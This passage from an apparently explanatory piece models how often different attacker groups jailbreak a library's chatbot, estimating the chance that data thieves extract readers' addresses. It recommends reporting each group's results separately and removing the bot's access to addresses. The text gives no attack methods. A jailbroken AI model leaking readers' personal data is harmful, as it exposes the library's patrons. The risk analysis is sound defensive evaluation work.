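| Hobbyists | 100 | 50% / 80% | 50 / 80 | Nearly 100% / nearly 100% |
| Local authors | 20 | 5% / 20% | 1 / 4 | 64% / 99% |
| Data thieves | 5 | 1% / 10% | 0.05 / 0.5 | 5% / 41% |

With the current mix, about 251 of the 2,125 attackers succeed, or 11.8%. If the library halved the curious readers' success rate, the overall rate would fall to 7.1%, even though readers' addresses would be as exposed as before. The evaluator should therefore report each group separately, along with the cheapest and fastest success in each.

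The last column assumes that people succeed or fail independently. The number of data thieves is the least reliable figure in the table because the library has no record of them. If there were 50 instead of five, the chance that at least one obtains an address would be 39% with the current mix and over 99% with the hostile one.

The library might accept 200 or even 600 spoiled novels a year, but it would be unwise to risk exposing readers' addresses based on a guess about how many thieves there are. The chatbot doesn't need addresses to renew a loan, so the library can remove its access to them. Then even the strongest attacker can't get an address by jailbreaking it.
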